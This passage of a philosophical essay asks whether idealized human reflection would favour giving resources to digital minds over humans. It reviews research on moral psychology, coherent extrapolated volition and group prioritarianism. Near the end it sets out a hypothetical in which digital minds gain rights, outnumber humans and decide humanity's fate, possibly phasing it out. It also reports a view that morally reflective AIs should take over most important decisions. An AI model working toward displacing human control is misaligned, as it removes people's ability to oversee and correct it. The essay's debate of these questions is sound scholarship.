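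A longer course could help narrow down the three rules. With about 500 students in each group, the margin of error would be about six points, so a second session could distinguish the ceiling from the other two rules. A third could distinguish those two, which predict 71% and 63% agreement at that point. But all three rules assume that every session moves students in the same direction, and a week spent on the best replies to Rachels might bring agreement back down.

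Besides having more hours of class, idealized humans would know what a pig's life feels like to the pig, if there is anything to know, and what a digital mind feels. That knowledge could change people's views abruptly, in a way that trends across ordinary lessons would not reveal. Even unanimous opposition to factory farming would still be far from the 100-unit verdict.

### Explaining partiality away

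The case for the prediction therefore depends on why people are partial. If partiality comes from biases that people would disown once they noticed them, idealized humans could be far more impartial than we are, even if an hour of teaching has little effect.

*Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, by Caviola and Greene, makes this kind of argument, most clearly with the footbridge case. In one experiment, 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the bridge by hand, but 59% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trap door. A later study found that physical force affects such judgments in 45 countries. Yet hardly anyone thinks physical force should matter. If a friend phoned from the bridge for advice, you wouldn't ask whether they would have to push the man by hand.

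As a forecast, the argument has three steps: some feature influences people's judgments, they would call it irrelevant if they noticed its influence, and they would then stop relying on it. Caviola and Greene suggest that similar doubts could apply to much of our resistance to utilitarianism. Evolution may have made us favour ourselves and those close to us for reasons unrelated to morality. People also favour their own group even when the groups are based on something as arbitrary as a colour preference.

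Feelings also scale poorly with numbers. Saving 1,000 lives doesn't feel 100 times better than saving 10. Someone comparing the 100 units of well-being that humans could have with the 100,000 that digital minds could have may feel hardly any difference. Idealized humans would presumably correct for that.

Attachment to the status quo is another candidate. Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. But when researchers asked people to imagine already living in one, and that life outside would be different or worse, most preferred to stay. We can reverse the 100-unit case in the same way by imagining that digital minds already hold all 100 units and that humans could take them, which would reduce total well-being from 100,000 to 100. Someone who would neither hand over the resources in the first case nor take them in the second may be attached to whichever arrangement already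 exists, though they may also object to taking things from anyone.

There is some direct evidence that reflection makes people care more about total happiness. According to Caviola and Greene, people generally think it is good to add a happy person to the world, but they often judge populations by average happiness. They may prefer 1,000 people who are as happy as possible to 100,000 who are half as happy, although the larger group has 50 times as much total happiness. Some even prefer to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffer less than everyone else. People focus less on averages when they think more carefully. This finding gives the prediction only limited support, because giving everything to the digital minds maximizes average well-being as well as the total. It matters more for whether people would want to create vast numbers of minds that are only moderately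 happy.

History provides a different argument. Evan Williams, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, challenges readers to name one society other than our own that didn't oppress people over race, gender or religion, start needless wars or approve of torture. Most of these errors involved too little concern for someone. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we probably make similar errors now, and gives the suffering of wild animals as a likely example. Most people have never thought about it. If reflection mainly brings neglected beings to people's attention, it should keep widening their concern, possibly to include digital minds.

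### Explaining impartiality away

Each of these arguments has a weak point. If everyone stopped caring about physical force, that alone might raise approval of killing the man only from 31% to 59%, because many people object to using the trap door too. Approval might even fall if people came to reject both methods. Caviola and Greene acknowledge that calling a feature morally irrelevant is itself a value judgment, and that psychology can't prove utilitarianism right.

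The second step, in which people disown the influence, is much less plausible for families than for trap doors. A mother who learns that evolution explains her love for her son will rarely conclude that she should love him less. People might or might not disown loyalty to their species. Many of the Americans in Caviola's experiments thought it acceptable for aliens to favour aliens, so they seem to have regarded such loyalty as a reason rather than a bias.

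Impartial judgments have causes too, and some are unflattering. Caviola and Greene report that people with damage to a brain region that brings emotion into decisions are unusually willing to push the man off the footbridge. So are people with some forms of psychopathy and people who have trouble identifying their own emotions. Other kinds of brain damage have the opposite effect. Caviola and Greene cite these results in support of Greene's dual-process model, but a critic of utilitarianism could use them to argue that the utilitarian answer comes from an emotional deficit. Utilitarians also rely on our aversion to pain, which is a product of evolution. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a value, idealized humans would have few values left.

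The historical pattern also doesn't clearly point toward maximizing well-being. People identify past moral errors using their present values, so a society that cares about more beings than its ancestors did will find that its ancestors cared about too few. Concern has also narrowed in some ways, since fewer people now believe they owe anything to gods or to the spirits of the dead. And the opponents of slavery mostly demanded freedom and rights for enslaved people, rather than arguing that resources should go to whoever would gain the most well-being. If that pattern continued, digital minds might gain protection from harm without gaining a claim to everything humans have.

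### Where people start

Two people can reason clearly and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both begin with three beliefs: that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, that we should bring about the largest total of well-being, and that replacing humanity would be wrong. On reflection, they see that they can't keep all three if super-beneficiaries are possible. One is 90% confident in maximizing and 60% confident that replacement is wrong, so she drops her objection to replacement. The other has the opposite confidence levels and gives up maximizing. They know the same facts and neither has made a logical mistake, yet they now disagree completely about the 100 units. More time would lead them to agree only if one of them found a reason to revise their initial confidence.

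Some people may not want to resolve the conflict. Bentham's Bulldog considers readers who care no more about consistency in ethics than in their taste in food. Such people could keep all three beliefs and decide each case as it comes. Much of the appeal of impartial welfarism is that a single principle covers every case, so how far reflection leads people toward it may depend on how much they want a system.

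The order of the arguments matters for a similar reason. Someone who first accepts that large gains to some people can outweigh losses to others may dismiss a later argument about the separateness of persons that could have persuaded them had they heard it first. Idealized humans could consider the arguments in every order, but ten arguments have 3,628,800 orders. If half of these led to impartial welfarism and half away from it, someone would still have to decide which conclusion to accept. Reflection could also widen existing disagreements, as it did when the deciders in Kurschilgen's study had to say what was right before dividing money.

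Writers who have studied convergence directly doubt that it would happen. Forethought expects that if there are no objective moral facts, people who start from different views are unlikely to converge on the very specific values that a near-ideal future would require. If there are such facts, they may be too alien to motivate anyone. Still, people can reach a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought gives the example of aircraft, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, because engineers set out to build them. So it matters whether idealized humans would all aim for the same thing. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, also from Forethought, describes convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating. The prediction about digital minds requires only that convergence be widespread and motivating.

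In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, the AI company Anthropic hopes that its Claude models will follow a universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, but humanity's moral traditions would reach a "basin of consensus" as they developed, it hopes the models will follow that consensus. If neither exists, it wants them to rely on the ideals in its own document, refined by further reflection.

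### What the procedure changes, and for whom

Humans can be idealized in many ways, and the method might affect their moral conclusions. People give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas posed in a foreign language, apparently because it dampens their emotions, so the same person with the same facts can reach different verdicts in English and in Spanish. Idealizing people by making them calmer might bring them closer to impartial welfarism, while making them feel every loss more vividly might not, depending partly on whose losses they felt.

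Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition includes two conditions that could have large effects of this kind. The first is that people would be more like the people they wish they were, which would make someone more impartial if they wish they were more generous to strangers, but less impartial if they wish they were a more devoted father. The second is that people would have "grown up farther together", which might lead them to agree because they had heard each other's arguments or because they had learned to conform.

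The proposal also extrapolates only the wishes of living humans, which Moret thinks may lead to the neglect of animals and digital minds (*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*). Moret compares this with extrapolating only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of an AI company. Everyone else's interests would then count only as far as those men, or that executive, came to care about them. They might be perfectly fair, but few people would accept the risk.

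Moret considers the risk greater for animals and digital minds, because people care more about those who are close and similar to them, and because of factory farming. If men had raised and killed other humans on that scale, we would trust an extrapolation of men's wishes much less. This is reasonable as a point about probabilities, but it infers what idealized humans would want from what ordinary humans do, and many people who buy cheap chicken have never seen where it comes from. Moret doesn't predict that reflective humans would be callous, but denies that we can count on them to be impartial. Even a small chance of neglect is enough for the argument, because neglect could lead to astronomical amounts of suffering.

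Moret's alternative is to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including digital minds once they exist. The outcome can depend heavily on which beings' wishes the AI counts. If it tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create a trillion digital minds with very simple wishes, which would outnumber eight billion humans and make up more than 99% of the total. The future could then go to digital minds even if no human ever became an impartial welfarist. Moret rejects this rule and proposes that the AI instead act at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of the beings who already exist, who would know that any minds they chose to create would later have a say too. The future would then depend on what the existing beings want.

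### People who have thought about it for years

People who have written about these questions at length are closer to idealized humans than students are after an hour of class. They are few and unrepresentative, but if careful thought reliably led to one answer, we would expect them to agree more than they do.

One philosopher has tried to show that even consequentialists who value only well-being can refuse to let super-beneficiaries replace humanity. The difficulty is that the replacement could happen in small steps. If one happy human is replaced with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being, both total and average well-being rise. This could be repeated until no humans are left. According to most theories on which only well-being matters, including those that give extra weight to the worst-off, every step is an improvement, so the final result is too.

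The proposed solution, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to the worst-off groups. The well-being of each group counts for less as it grows. If we measure this with square roots and humans get *h* of the 100 units, the value of the outcome is

√(1,000 × (100 − *h*)) + √*h*

This is highest when 100 − *h* = 1,000*h*, so humans keep about 0.1 units. If we use logarithms instead, each group gets 50 units, so the choice of curve changes the human share by a factor of about 500. The square-root version leaves humans no more than ordinary maximizing does when humans have diminishing returns. The result also depends on what counts as a group. If everyone is a group of one, the theory again supports replacement.

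The philosopher accepts that we can't compare worlds that contain different groups, because otherwise people could improve the world just by inventing new groups. Awkwardly, this implies that creating a new group by oppressing people doesn't make the world worse. The philosopher accepts this partly "in the interests of humanity" and assumes from the start that sacrificing everyone to a utility monster would be wrong. The theory therefore shows that someone can share most of the premises of the case for replacement without accepting its conclusion, but it isn't evidence that reflection leads people to reject replacement.

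Bentham's Bulldog is much more willing to follow arguments to strange conclusions, and wants to hand most important decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their values when they find good reasons to, partly because he expects humans to ignore such reasons. If wise AIs told people to make drastic changes for the sake of wild animals or digital minds, most would carry on as before, like those who decide that eating meat is wrong and keep eating it. This forecast is about ordinary humans with excellent advice, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks our idealized selves would care about whatever is objectively valuable. Still, the forecast suggests that idealization would have to change what motivates people as well as give them better information.

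Even committed impartial welfarists can want very different futures. Some think that adding a happy life improves the world only if its well-being is above a certain level. Others want to maximize total well-being, and Bentham's Bulldog estimates that by their measure, the first group's ideal world might contain only about 1% of the achievable value. The first group might consider the total-maximizers' ideal world worse than nothing if it consisted of huge numbers of barely happy lives. The two groups could agree about the 100 units, since minds in constant bliss would probably be above anyone's threshold, and still disagree about which digital minds to create.

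Other authors have moved toward keeping humans in charge. One is James Hughes, a transhumanist, meaning someone who favours using technology to enhance humans. In 2010, the bioethicist Nick Agar argued against Hughes and others that our values depend on what kind of beings we are, so we have no reason to want to become something else. After fifteen years of disagreement, Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, still rejects Agar's case against gradual enhancement but thinks it is a good argument against creating alien machine minds. Hughes's long reflection led him away from the predicted view, but he is only one person, and AI also changed a great deal in those years, so new facts may have mattered more than new arguments.

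Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose legal personhood for AI, but much of their disagreement with the prediction is about facts. They argue that current AI systems are probably not conscious, and that even if they are, they lack the unified and lasting experience that human personhood depends on. They also fear that granting AI almost any rights would lead to more rights until humans lost control. But Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, thinks it is wrong to rule out AI personhood just because a mind runs on silicon, and says that rights should stay with humans "at least in the short-term".

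Someone could accept all of this and still favour digital minds that clearly had rich and lasting experiences. Hoel and Aguirre would rather avoid the choice, and recommend building AI from networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

### Choosing rights without choosing replacement

Humanity could also give way to digital minds without ever deciding to. An essay on digital minds that want to run their own lives describes how this might happen. People might create such minds as companions, copies of dead relatives or versions of themselves, and then grant them property and votes because it seemed unjust not to. The digital minds could become richer and more numerous than humans, and would then decide what happens to us.

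Digital minds might find humans wasteful even if they shared our values. The essay compares humanity to a group of people who could live well only at a cost of a trillion dollars. Others might eventually decide to phase the group out humanely. But digital minds could keep humans around out of gratitude, respect for the law or the kind of affection people have for their grandparents, especially if doing so took almost none of their resources. The author doesn't predict that humans would endorse their own replacement, and expects most people today to find the idea unsettling or abhorrent. If humanity disappeared this way, it would show that people had granted digital minds rights without foreseeing the result, not that reflection had made people impartial welfarists.

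The essay suggests a test of whether a reflective person is impartial. An idealized human and an exact digital copy, with the same memories, values and information, each divide the 100 units. If the original keeps them for biological humans and the copy gives them to digital minds, at least one is favouring its own side.
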